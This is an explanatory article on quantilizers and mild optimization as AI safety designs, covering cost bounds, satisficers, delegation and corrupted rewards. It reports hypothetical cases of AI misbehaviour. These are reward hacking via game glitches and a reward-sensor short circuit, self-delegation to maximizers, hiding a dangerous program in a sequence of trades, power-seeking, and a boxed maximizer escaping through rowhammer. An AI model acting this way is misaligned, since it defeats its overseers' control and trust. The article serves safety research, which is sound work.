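# Quantilizers and mild optimization: limiting how far an AI departs from human-like behavior

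## The problem before 2015: goals that are dangerous to maximize

A quantilizer is a theoretical design for an AI system that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, such as those a human might take, instead of always taking the one that scores best. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. The design belongs to a line of work on AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme. It assumes that a system that stays close to human behavior will be about as safe as a human. But people want such a system to do better than humans, and it is unclear how much of that safety remains when it does.

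### Maximizing an incomplete goal

The standard model of an ideal decision-maker in AI is the expected utility maximizer. It has a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome o a number U(o) for how good it is, and it has beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action a. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

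EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The maximizer takes the action with the highest average. Nothing else about the action affects the choice.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, includes her example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function counts money and has no term for a market crash. This function is a proxy utility, the utility function that the system actually has, which captures only part of what its designers want. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that an action causes but the proxy utility leaves out. Suppose that one trading plan earns an expected $10 million and leaves the market intact, while another earns an expected $10.1 million and causes a crash. The maximizer chooses the second plan, and would do so even if it earned only one cent more.

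The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in 2014, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the passage. If an objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe a situation, an optimizer will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will trade away any amount of a variable the objective omits for the smallest gain in one it includes. The trading system's objective includes the account balance but not the solvency of any other firm.

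The trading system has no wish to dominate anyone. It crashes the market because its calculation gives no weight to the crash. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to stories of AI disaster on the ground that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, since goals are separate from the ability to reach them. (*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes the passage.) That may well be right, but an AI can do this kind of harm without hostility.

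Economists know a broader version of the problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when someone pushes it to extremes. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of it:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect measure, so the options with the highest scores owe part of their score to luck.
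- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
- **Extremal:** the options with the very highest scores lie outside the range in which the proxy and the goal went together.
- **Adversarial:** some other agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

The four kinds of failure appear roughly in that order as optimization gets stronger. A designer who tests a weak system may therefore see a little regressional error, correct for it, and learn nothing about the extremal failures of a stronger system with the same utility function. Taylor and her co-authors give the example of a program that learns to play a video game and receives its score as a reward. If it becomes capable enough to find a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, so added capability makes it worse at what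 the programmers intended.

Bostrom's examples suggest that trying to write a better utility function tends to fail. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, retells one in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles into a grin. The programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Each patch rules out one bad plan that somebody thought of, and the AI's search moves on to the next. Taylor and colleagues think it is, or at least seems, impossibly difficult to write a complete and correct general-purpose objective by hand. They are therefore interested in what MIRI calls error tolerance, which means designing systems that avoid great harm even when the utility function is wrong.

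### Trying less hard

One kind of error tolerance is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. The standard example comes from *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars or continuing to make tiny improvements to its car-painting score.

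Mild optimization is different from low impact, which means keeping side effects small. A low-impact system is penalized for changing the world in ways the task does not need, but it may still minimize that penalty as hard as it can, and so exploit any flaw in the definition of impact. Taylor and her co-authors describe a system that builds a house under such a penalty. A family living in the house would affect the local economy and the owner's career, so the system can improve its score by building the house and keeping the owner out. A mild optimizer with the same penalty would be less likely to exploit the flaw. Mildness alone is also insufficient, because a plan that takes hardly any searching to find could still have enormous effects. The LessWrong entry therefore recommends combining both properties with a small, clearly achievable goal.

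Engineers already limit optimization in some cases. Makers of chess programs restrict how many moves ahead the program searches so that human opponents can enjoy the game. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Taylor and her co-authors cite both practices and call the second ad hoc. They add that many AI systems of 2016 were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. A general method would need a measure of how hard a system is optimizing, so that designers could penalize the excess, but nobody had a suitable one.

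Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more skeptical. It credits the 2016 agenda with the intuition behind the approach, which is that gaming a reward takes more optimization pressure than finding the behavior the designers want. But the DeepMind researchers do not expect a general limit on optimization to be worth the lost performance, because it weakens a system's planning and execution across the board. This objection does not undermine the intuition, but it means that researchers who propose mild optimization have to show how much performance it keeps as well as how much harm it prevents.

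### Why "good enough" is not enough

An older idea, satisficing, seems to offer a solution. It means searching for an option that meets a set threshold and accepting it without looking for the best. *Satisficing* (2022), by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced it in 1955. The paper reviews more than sixty years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the odds are known, but can do very well when they are not.

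Simon was describing people, who have limited time and information. A person looking for a good-enough plan comes across ordinary plans first and stops there, so human limits help keep the result ordinary. Bostrom suggested building the same rule into an AI, which might not have those limits.

The effect of a threshold depends on where the designers put it. Suppose they put it on the outcome, so that utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility. But the system can never be certain that the first car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999. It therefore still maximizes its confidence that at least one car is pink. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips. It would never assign exactly zero probability to having miscounted, so it would always have a reason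 to make more, or to build a huge computer and look for obscure ways it might have failed.

Suppose instead that the threshold is on the probability of success, so that the system may stop at any plan that is likely enough to work. Taylor and her co-authors imagine a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a threshold of 99.9%. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That plan has a better than 99.9% chance of meeting the target, so it passes. The threshold sets a minimum chance of success but doesn't limit the plan's scale. Whether the system does something sensible therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans, which the rule doesn't specify.

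Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. Danaher, who works through the same argument with a 95% threshold, says he does not know what to make of it because it is hard to say how seriously to take such far-fetched possibilities. His hesitation is fair if the question is how likely such a disaster is, because the example gives no probability for it. But in its agenda, MIRI sets a stricter standard by seeking guarantees that would hold for systems much more capable than any that existed in 2016, and a rule that permits the disaster cannot provide such a guarantee.

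There is another problem, which Stuart Armstrong raised in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A system that can modify itself, or build other systems, has an easy way to reach its target: turn the job over to a maximizer. Armstrong's argument is that, other things being equal,

E[U, if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists in its place]

because the maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes does not. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and building a maximizer is simple, then building one is the easier way to meet the threshold.

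One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, since nine meets her target, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the nine and take the ten, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. To meet her target, Sally therefore has to rewrite herself before the show begins.

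Several readers objected. One argued that Armstrong had set the problem up badly, because an agent whose utility function stops rising at nine paperclips gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. He is right, and it would still pursue certainty, as in the pink car example. Another reader asked why a satisficer that already meets its target would bother to change. Usually it would have no need to, and the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for those cases. But the weaker claim, that a satisficer has no reason to rule out becoming a maximizer, is still a serious objection to satisficing.

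The LessWrong entry describes satisficing as consistent but not stable under reflection, because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. A satisficer can also become a maximizer without dramatically modifying itself. At many points in a chain of reasoning, taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking a random high-ranking one, and a threshold on the final result gives no reason to prefer the random option.

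### Imitating a trusted human

Another approach is to have the system do what a person would do, instead of specifying outcomes. In the "Robust Human Imitation" section of the 2016 agenda, Taylor and her co-authors consider a system that aims to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. Nobody would then have to write down everything people care about. A trusted human trader, for example, already avoids crashing the market without a rule against it. Taylor and her co-authors argue that if the system pursues this target correctly, the outcome should be no worse than if the trusted human had had the AI's capabilities.

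It is hard to specify an objective that makes a system imitate a human correctly. If the objective is to predict what the human would have done, one way to score well is to perform brain surgery on the human to find out. The designers need a measurable objective on which better imitation always earns a better score and such tricks earn nothing.

In one approach the agenda sketches, system A answers questions in the style of a particular person, system B tries to tell A's answers from the person's real ones, and A is trained to fool B. How well this works depends on what B can judge. If B can judge grammar but not content, A will learn to produce grammatical answers that may be false. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer a person's goal from their behavior. It typically assumes that people act to achieve their goals, but the agenda describes real people as "often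 irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". The researchers knew of no work examining which tasks a system could imitate with any statistical guarantee.

They also doubted that imitation would scale to hard tasks. Their examples are an engineer who designs a new type of jet engine and a topologist who answers mathematical questions. To imitate the engineer, a system might have to learn a detailed psychological model of her, which could be much harder than learning engineering. They left the question open in 2016, before large language models had shown how much a system could learn by imitating human text.

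Even a system that imitates a human perfectly makes no better decisions than that human. If it acts exactly as a human trader would, it earns what the trader earns and makes the same mistakes, though it may be faster or cheaper.

Taylor worked on both sides of this problem. She joined MIRI as a full-time researcher in August 2015, according to Nate Soares in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* lists her as a collaborator on a $227,212 grant to Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute for algorithms that learn human preferences from imperfect human behavior. MIRI announced her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, in November 2015, and she presented it in February 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI, a major annual AI conference.

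The paper proposes an agent that falls between the human trader and the maximizer. The designers want better trades than the human makes, and they want to limit the hidden harm, although they cannot list what that harm includes. MIRI described the agent as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. The utility function steers it toward better results, and the record of what humans tend to do keeps it away from strange ones.

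## The 2015–2016 proposal: how a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

Taylor's agent needs a list of possible actions, a proxy utility function, a base distribution and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution γ gives each action a its probability γ(a) under some pattern of behavior that the designers trust, such as human behavior. The number q sets how selective the agent is.

### Drawing from the top of the base distribution

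The agent chooses as follows:

1. It works out the expected proxy utility of every action and ranks the actions from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities γ(a), and stops when the total reaches q.
3. It draws one action at random from the part above the stopping point, in proportion to γ.

An agent that does this is a q-quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% of actions, measured by their total probability rather than their number. Suppose a human trader chooses among four plans. The table gives each plan's expected profit, in millions of dollars, and the probability that a quantilizer picks it.

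| Plan | Expected profit | q = 1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.15 | q = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 100% |
| B | 8 | 10% | 25% | 66.7% | 0 |
| C | 5 | 25% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average profit | | 3.75 | 6.38 | 8.67 | 10 |

At q = 1 the agent draws from everything the human might do, so it imitates the human and the column equals γ. At q = 0.4 it drops plan D, and the other plans keep their relative probabilities.

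Sometimes the slice includes only part of an action's probability. At q = 0.1, plan A supplies 5 percentage points of the slice and plan B supplies only 5 of its 10, so the agent picks each half the time. If several actions tie at the stopping point, the definition also needs a rule for dividing the rest of the slice among them. Taylor orders them arbitrarily, as does Carey (2019) in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which restates Taylor's theorems with full proofs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remainder among the tied actions in proportion to γ. The choice of rule does not affect anything below.

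As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer, but only over the actions to which γ assigns nonzero probability. Suppose a plan E would earn $50 million by a method that no human trader would ever use. If γ(E) is exactly zero, the agent will never choose E, whatever the value of q. If γ(E) is one in a billion, an agent with q at or below one in a billion will choose it every time.

LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build. The design is therefore interesting mainly for what Taylor could prove about it.

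### The cost bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action above the stopping point has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, an action at the stopping point has that much or less, and an action below it has zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, which can be any number that is not negative. Taylor suggested measuring it against doing nothing: c(a) is the amount by which the action leaves the designers worse off, by their true values, than if the system had done nothing, or zero if it does not leave them worse off. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

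Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left side of this inequality, the cost bound, is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. MIRI wrote in 2015 that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

The designers don't have to know what c is. Suppose c(a) is the chance that trade a causes a market crash, and a human trader causes one with probability one in 10 million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on that trader causes one with probability at most 100 times higher, or one in 100,000, even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous. The same 100-fold limit applies to the expected amount of every other kind of harm that the proxy utility omits.

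The bound is also tight, as an example with 1,000 equally likely actions shows. Their proxy scores run from 1 to 1,000, one point apart, so that the example also shows the benefit. The action that scores 1,000 does hidden harm of 1,000,000, and the other 999 do none.

| Agent | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
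| q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 950.5 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 995.5 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the expected harm by ten, but the first cut adds 450 points to the average score and the second adds only 45. The gains depend on how the scores are spread out. If one action in the top ten were worth a thousand times as much as all the others, the second cut would add more than the first.

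This example is the worst case for the quantilizer, because the harmful action ranks first. If it ranked 50th, the 0.1-quantilizer would still have an expected harm of 10,000, but the 0.01-quantilizer and the maximizer would never take it. Designers cannot tell from the bound which case they are in.

*Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples, whereas a very thorough search might select only from bad ones. The comparison illustrates the probability of harm well but leaves out its size. In the table, even imitation has an expected harm of 1,000, because the possible disaster is so large that a one-in-1,000 chance of it still matters, and a quantilizer multiplies that risk.

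The proof also requires that c(a) is never negative, which means that actions have no hidden benefits. Suppose that one human action does hidden harm of 1,000,000 and another, equally likely, does hidden good of 1,000,000, so the human's average hidden cost is zero. If a quantilizer keeps the harmful action and drops the beneficial one, its expected cost is positive and therefore exceeds any multiple of the human's. Carey extends the guarantee to cases with hidden benefits of at most b. The bound on the quantilizer's expected cost then rises by b × (1 − q)/q, which is 9b at q = 0.1.

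### Why nothing else does better under the same bound

Taylor also proved that, among all agents that satisfy the cost bound for every possible hidden cost, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. Designers might require the bound to hold for every possible cost because they do not know which one is real.

The proof has two steps. Take any agent that meets the bound, and let P(a) be its probability of taking action a. Pick one action, a*, and consider a hidden cost of 1/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost under γ is γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1, so the bound allows the agent an expected cost of at most 1/q. Its actual expected cost is P(a*)/γ(a*). Therefore

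P(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q

Since a* could have been any action, the agent has to obey the quantilizer's cap on every one of them. (If γ(a*) is zero, the agent may not take a* at all, since any positive chance of taking it would break the bound.)

The second step is to find the distribution that maximizes expected utility within the caps. If a lower-scoring action has some probability while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, moving probability from the first to the second raises expected utility. Repeating this until no such move remains produces the q-quantilizer, which fills actions to their caps from the highest-scoring down until the probabilities add up to 1.

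This explains why the agent has to choose at random. Readers on LessWrong have asked why it should not always take the action at the 99th percentile, or skip the top 1% and draw from the next 9%. In the 1,000-action example, an agent that always takes the action ranked tenth takes it 1,000 times as often as the human does. If that action is the harmful one, the agent does as much harm as a maximizer could. Carey notes that agents that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations have the same weakness if they always choose the same action. When the possible actions form a continuum, γ gives each single action probability zero, so the loss from always choosing the same one has no limit.

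Skipping the top 1% helps if the designers have reason to think the disasters are there, for example because the very highest scores tend to come from software bugs. But then they know something about the hidden cost, and Taylor's theorem is about designers who know only that γ is fairly safe on average. If the designers know more than that, a different agent may well be better.

### Errors placed by an adversary

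In January 2016 Taylor reinterpreted the same result as a response to Goodhart's law. Here the proxy utility U is an estimate of the true utility V. The estimate is accurate on average for ordinary actions, in that the average gap between U and V under γ is at most some number k. This bound doesn't specify how the error is distributed, so the error could be small everywhere, or zero for almost all actions and enormous for a few rare ones.

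Now imagine an adversary who knows how the agent chooses and may place the errors anywhere, as long as their average under γ stays within k. The adversary has no reason to make any action better than it looks, so every error is an overestimate, and U − V behaves exactly like a hidden cost. Against a maximizer, the adversary puts the whole error on the one action the maximizer will take. If that action has probability one in a million under γ, its true utility can be a million times k below its score. Against a quantilizer the adversary can do no worse than k/q, so the agent's guaranteed true utility is

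(expected proxy utility of the q-quantilizer) − k/q

Taylor showed that the best strategy against this adversary is a quantilizer for some value of q, or doing nothing if no quantilizer has a guarantee above zero. The four trading plans show how the right q depends on k. The entries are guaranteed true profits in millions of dollars.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 1 | 3.55 | 2.75 | **1.75** |
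| q = 0.4 | 5.88 | **3.88** | 1.38 |
| q = 0.15 | **7.33** | 2.00 | −4.67 |
| q = 0.05 | 6.00 | −10.00 | −30.00 |

If the proxy is nearly right about what the human does, the designers can be selective. At k = 2 they do best with plain imitation, and at k = 4 they should leave the system off, because even imitation guarantees a loss of $0.25 million. But to use the formula, they would need to estimate k, which measures the errors they failed to notice.

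The assumption is pessimistic because real errors do not come from an adversary. It is less artificial than it sounds, though, since a powerful search for high scores will find the actions that the proxy overrates even if no adversary put them there. The pessimism also has a drawback, which is that the bound applies to an improbable cure as much as to an improbable catastrophe. *Mild optimization* points out that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them.

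### Handing the job to a maximizer

A satisficer has no reason to rule out building a maximizer, so its successor may not think the way it does. This means a satisficer is not reflectively stable in the sense Yudkowsky uses in *Reflective stability*.

A quantilizer takes any action, including building a maximizer, with at most 1/q times that action's probability under γ. If a human given the task would build an unrestricted maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000, however high the expected utility. MIRI observed that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. The same reasoning applies to other strange plans, such as MIRI's examples of lowering cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness and seizing control of resources because they help with almost any goal.

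The argument assumes that all forms of delegation combined are rare under γ: writing an optimizing program, modifying the agent's own code, or setting up a process that optimizes elsewhere. A competent maximizer would earn a very high proxy score, so these actions probably rank near the top, and the quantilizer will take them about as often as the cap permits. If they rank at the very top and make up 1% of what humans do, a 0.01-quantilizer will delegate every time.

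How often people would respond to a task by building an optimizer depends on the people. A stock trader told to place an order will almost never write a new AI system. A software engineer with a hard scheduling problem might well write an optimizer, since that is a normal way to solve it. *Mild optimization* suggests that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would at some point get lazy and build an AI to do its work. A quantilizer is therefore less free than a satisficer to build a maximizer, but it can still do so if γ gives that action some probability. Because the cap makes delegation unlikely without ruling it out, a quantilizer is not strictly reflectively stable.

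### Is it only a maximizer with a small vocabulary?

In November 2021 a contributor to LessWrong argued that quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of restricting how much an AI can output. Picking one item out of 1/q takes log2(1/q) bits of information, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. The contributor claimed that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose whole strategy must fit into that many bits, give or take a constant. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it, so the contributor regarded quantilizers as a failure.

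A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ should do about as well as a maximizer with roughly n bits of output. Let s be the best strategy that can be written in n bits. If strategies are random strings of bits, about one in 2ⁿ begins with the n bits of s and so carries it out. The top 1/2ⁿ of strategies must then do at least as well as s, and the quantilizer draws only from those. Conversely, a short program can generate a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first such strategy should appear around position 2ⁿ, and writing down that position takes roughly n bits. A maximizer with slightly more than n bits of output can therefore name a strategy as good as the quantilizer's.

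Both steps are sound if γ is uniform over all strategies, or close to it. But a uniform distribution is a poor base, and Taylor suggested human behavior instead. One reply on LessWrong gave the example of a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to make any coffee. If people operate the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on them can draw entirely from successful attempts, using two bits of optimization.

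With a human-like γ, the first half of the argument fails because a plan's probability no longer depends on how many bits it takes to write down. Suppose a harmful plan has the highest proxy score and fits into 20 bits, but a human would carry it out only one time in a trillion. A maximizer with 20 bits of output is certain to choose it, and so is a quantilizer over random strings with q at about one in a million. A quantilizer over human actions with the same q chooses it at most one time in a million.

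The second half survives in a changed form, because the list now consists of samples of human behavior. The same reply described the coffee robot's quantilizer as a human imitator plus a superintelligence that may output only two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed. This description is fair, but it is not an objection to the design. Suppose a maximizer may choose any of 100 samples of what a human would do. An action is at most 100 times as likely to appear among the 100 samples as in a single one, so this maximizer is subject to the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer. The reply added that two systems with equivalent choices may still work differently inside. A powerful maximizer behind a two-bit channel might look for another way out, such as rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. The cost bound would not cover such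 an attack, because it covers only the actions that the agent draws.

The rest of the objection concerns usefulness. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) points out that quantilizing adds only a few bits of optimization to the base distribution, and that it takes a lot of computation if the agent has to find good actions by sampling. Ten bits means q of about 0.001 and around 1,000 samples. Each further bit doubles both the number of samples and the hidden cost that the bound allows. If only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs about 30 bits, and the bound then permits a billion times the human's expected hidden cost.

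## Limits, repairs and first tests, 2015–2022

The value of the guarantee depends on the base distribution, γ. A billionfold increase in expected harm might be acceptable if people doing the task almost never caused any harm. In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues called the choice of γ the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from γ has to be safe, but a random draw from its top 1% also has to be likely to solve the task.

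### Choosing the base distribution

Let s be the probability that a draw from γ solves the task, and c the probability that it causes a catastrophe. For the agent to solve the task reliably, q must be at most s, since a larger slice must include failures. The cost bound then allows a catastrophe with probability up to c/q, which is at least c/s. The guarantee is therefore useful only if catastrophes are much rarer than solutions.

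Suppose c is one in a million. If people solve the task half the time, q can be 0.5, and the bound on the probability of catastrophe is two in a million. If they would solve it only once in a billion tries, the bound is 1,000, which rules out nothing. To bring it down to one in 1,000, the designers would need a γ with c below one in a trillion. They could not confirm that by watching people work, because it would take trillions of attempts.

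Designers may also set q too low without noticing. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action in only 1% of runs, so there is a more than one-in-three chance that the action never appears in a hundred test runs. Designers who see a higher average score and no harm may cut q further.

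In some tasks no value of q works, because every high-scoring action does hidden harm. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggested arranging the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. An AI told to make one paperclip would get some steel and simple tools, and its utility would stop rising at one paperclip. If one safe plan works, many similar ones probably do too, and they would make up much of the slice. But people have to foresee the safe plan, so the method is most useful for tasks they already know how to do.

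Designers could avoid modeling people by treating all options as equally likely. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that quantilizers with such a uniform γ still tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping their options open. (Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers these quantilizers.) In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer stays alive under four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival, and a quantilizer with q = 1/3 does the same. With q = 2/3, the quantilizer picks at random between the two best outcomes, so it survives for certain under two assignments and half the time under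 the other four.

The theorem counts goals, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seize power. It also depends on γ being uniform. If γ describes people who rarely try to take control, the quantilizer's cap keeps such attempts rare too, at least for moderate q. The result is therefore a good reason to put in the work of basing γ on human behavior.

### Many choices in a row

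The cost bound covers a single draw, but a useful system makes many choices. Taylor showed how much this matters with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and γ is uniform. With q = 12.5%, there are two ways to quantilize:

- **Jointly:** the agent ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and draws from the top eighth, which contains the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its average total is about 1.67.
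- **Separately:** the agent draws each number from the top eighth of its own game, between 0.875 and 1. Its average total is 1.875.

Suppose all the hidden harm lies in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875. Under γ, such a pair comes up one time in 64. The separate quantilizer always picks such a pair, so its expected harm is 64 times that of γ. The joint quantilizer picks such a pair an eighth of the time, so its expected harm is 8 times that of γ.

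With n separate choices, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ, which at q = 12.5% is about a billion after ten choices. Quantilizing all ten choices jointly keeps the factor at 8 but gives the agent only three bits of selection to spread across them. A system that acts for a year under one such bound would hardly differ from the human it copies.

Quantilizing each choice separately would be fine if harm were additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the harms from individual choices. Each choice would then have at most 1/q times its usual expected harm, and so would the total. Taylor's stock-trading example shows why this assumption can be dangerous. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and γ gives each option a probability of one half. Elsewhere, a computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the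 AI chooses its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI, no single trade does any harm. Each trade is only twice as likely as under γ, so by the additive measure this trader is at most twice as harmful as a random one, even though a random trader would practically never produce the program.

Taylor added that an agent that quantilized each trade separately would not produce the coded program either. She objected to the weaker standard, which would approve a system that did. She asked for a constraint between the two that would exclude the program but still permit ordinary repeated choices. One reader proposed enforcing the bound only for hidden costs that an efficient program could learn to compute. Engineers could then train the agent against a second system that searches for a cost on which the agent does badly. This would be much more practical, but it would not guarantee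 protection against harms too complicated for the second system to learn.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a version for finite Markov decision processes. These are models with a limited number of states, in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities and each state carries a reward. Kosoy assumes that hidden harm has the same structure as reward: each state has an unknown penalty, and the total harm is the average penalty over time, with the same discount for later states as the reward has. The agent then chooses the policy, or rule for acting, that maximizes

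average reward − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time in that state to the human's)

Here η is an upper bound on the average hidden harm the human does. Suppose the human spends one minute in 10,000 in some state and the agent spends one in 100 there, which is 100 times as often. If no other state has a higher ratio, the agent's guaranteed result is its average reward minus 100η. The limit thus applies to how often the agent visits a state, regardless of the actions that led there.

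Kosoy proved that a computer can find the guaranteed value of the best policy, and a policy as close to the best as desired, in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The difficulty is the assumption that harm is a property of states. In the stock-trading example, this holds only if each state includes the whole record of past trades. A million trades have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible records, so a method whose running time grows with the number of states is useless there.

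Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a different problem, in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their simplest quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It uses a reward threshold instead of a fixed fraction, and its base distribution is uniform over states.

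The guarantee requires that corrupt states are rare and good ones common. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let f be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states, and assume that for any δ at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states then pass the threshold, and in the worst case all the corrupt ones are among them, with a true reward of zero. The agent's expected true reward is therefore at least

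δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the quantilizer loses at most about 0.06 of a possible reward of 1 per step, while an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly all of it. If 10% are corrupt, the quantilizer can lose up to 0.53.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method for maximizing reward.

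| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Empty tiles were worth 0.1, so all three thresholds selected the same tiles. An even draw among them would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles were close to these averages, but the agent did worse with one, so it was not drawing evenly. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile got nothing.

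In most environments an agent cannot stay in one good state. Drawing at random from high-scoring policies does not solve this, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a general version of the quantilizer that draws from policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. They described it as unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every policy first.

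### Hidden benefits

The cost bound assumes that actions have no hidden benefits, but Taylor worried that many ordinary actions might have enormous ones. Because small causes can have large and distant consequences (butterfly effects), most of what people do might turn out either very good or very bad, and a quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

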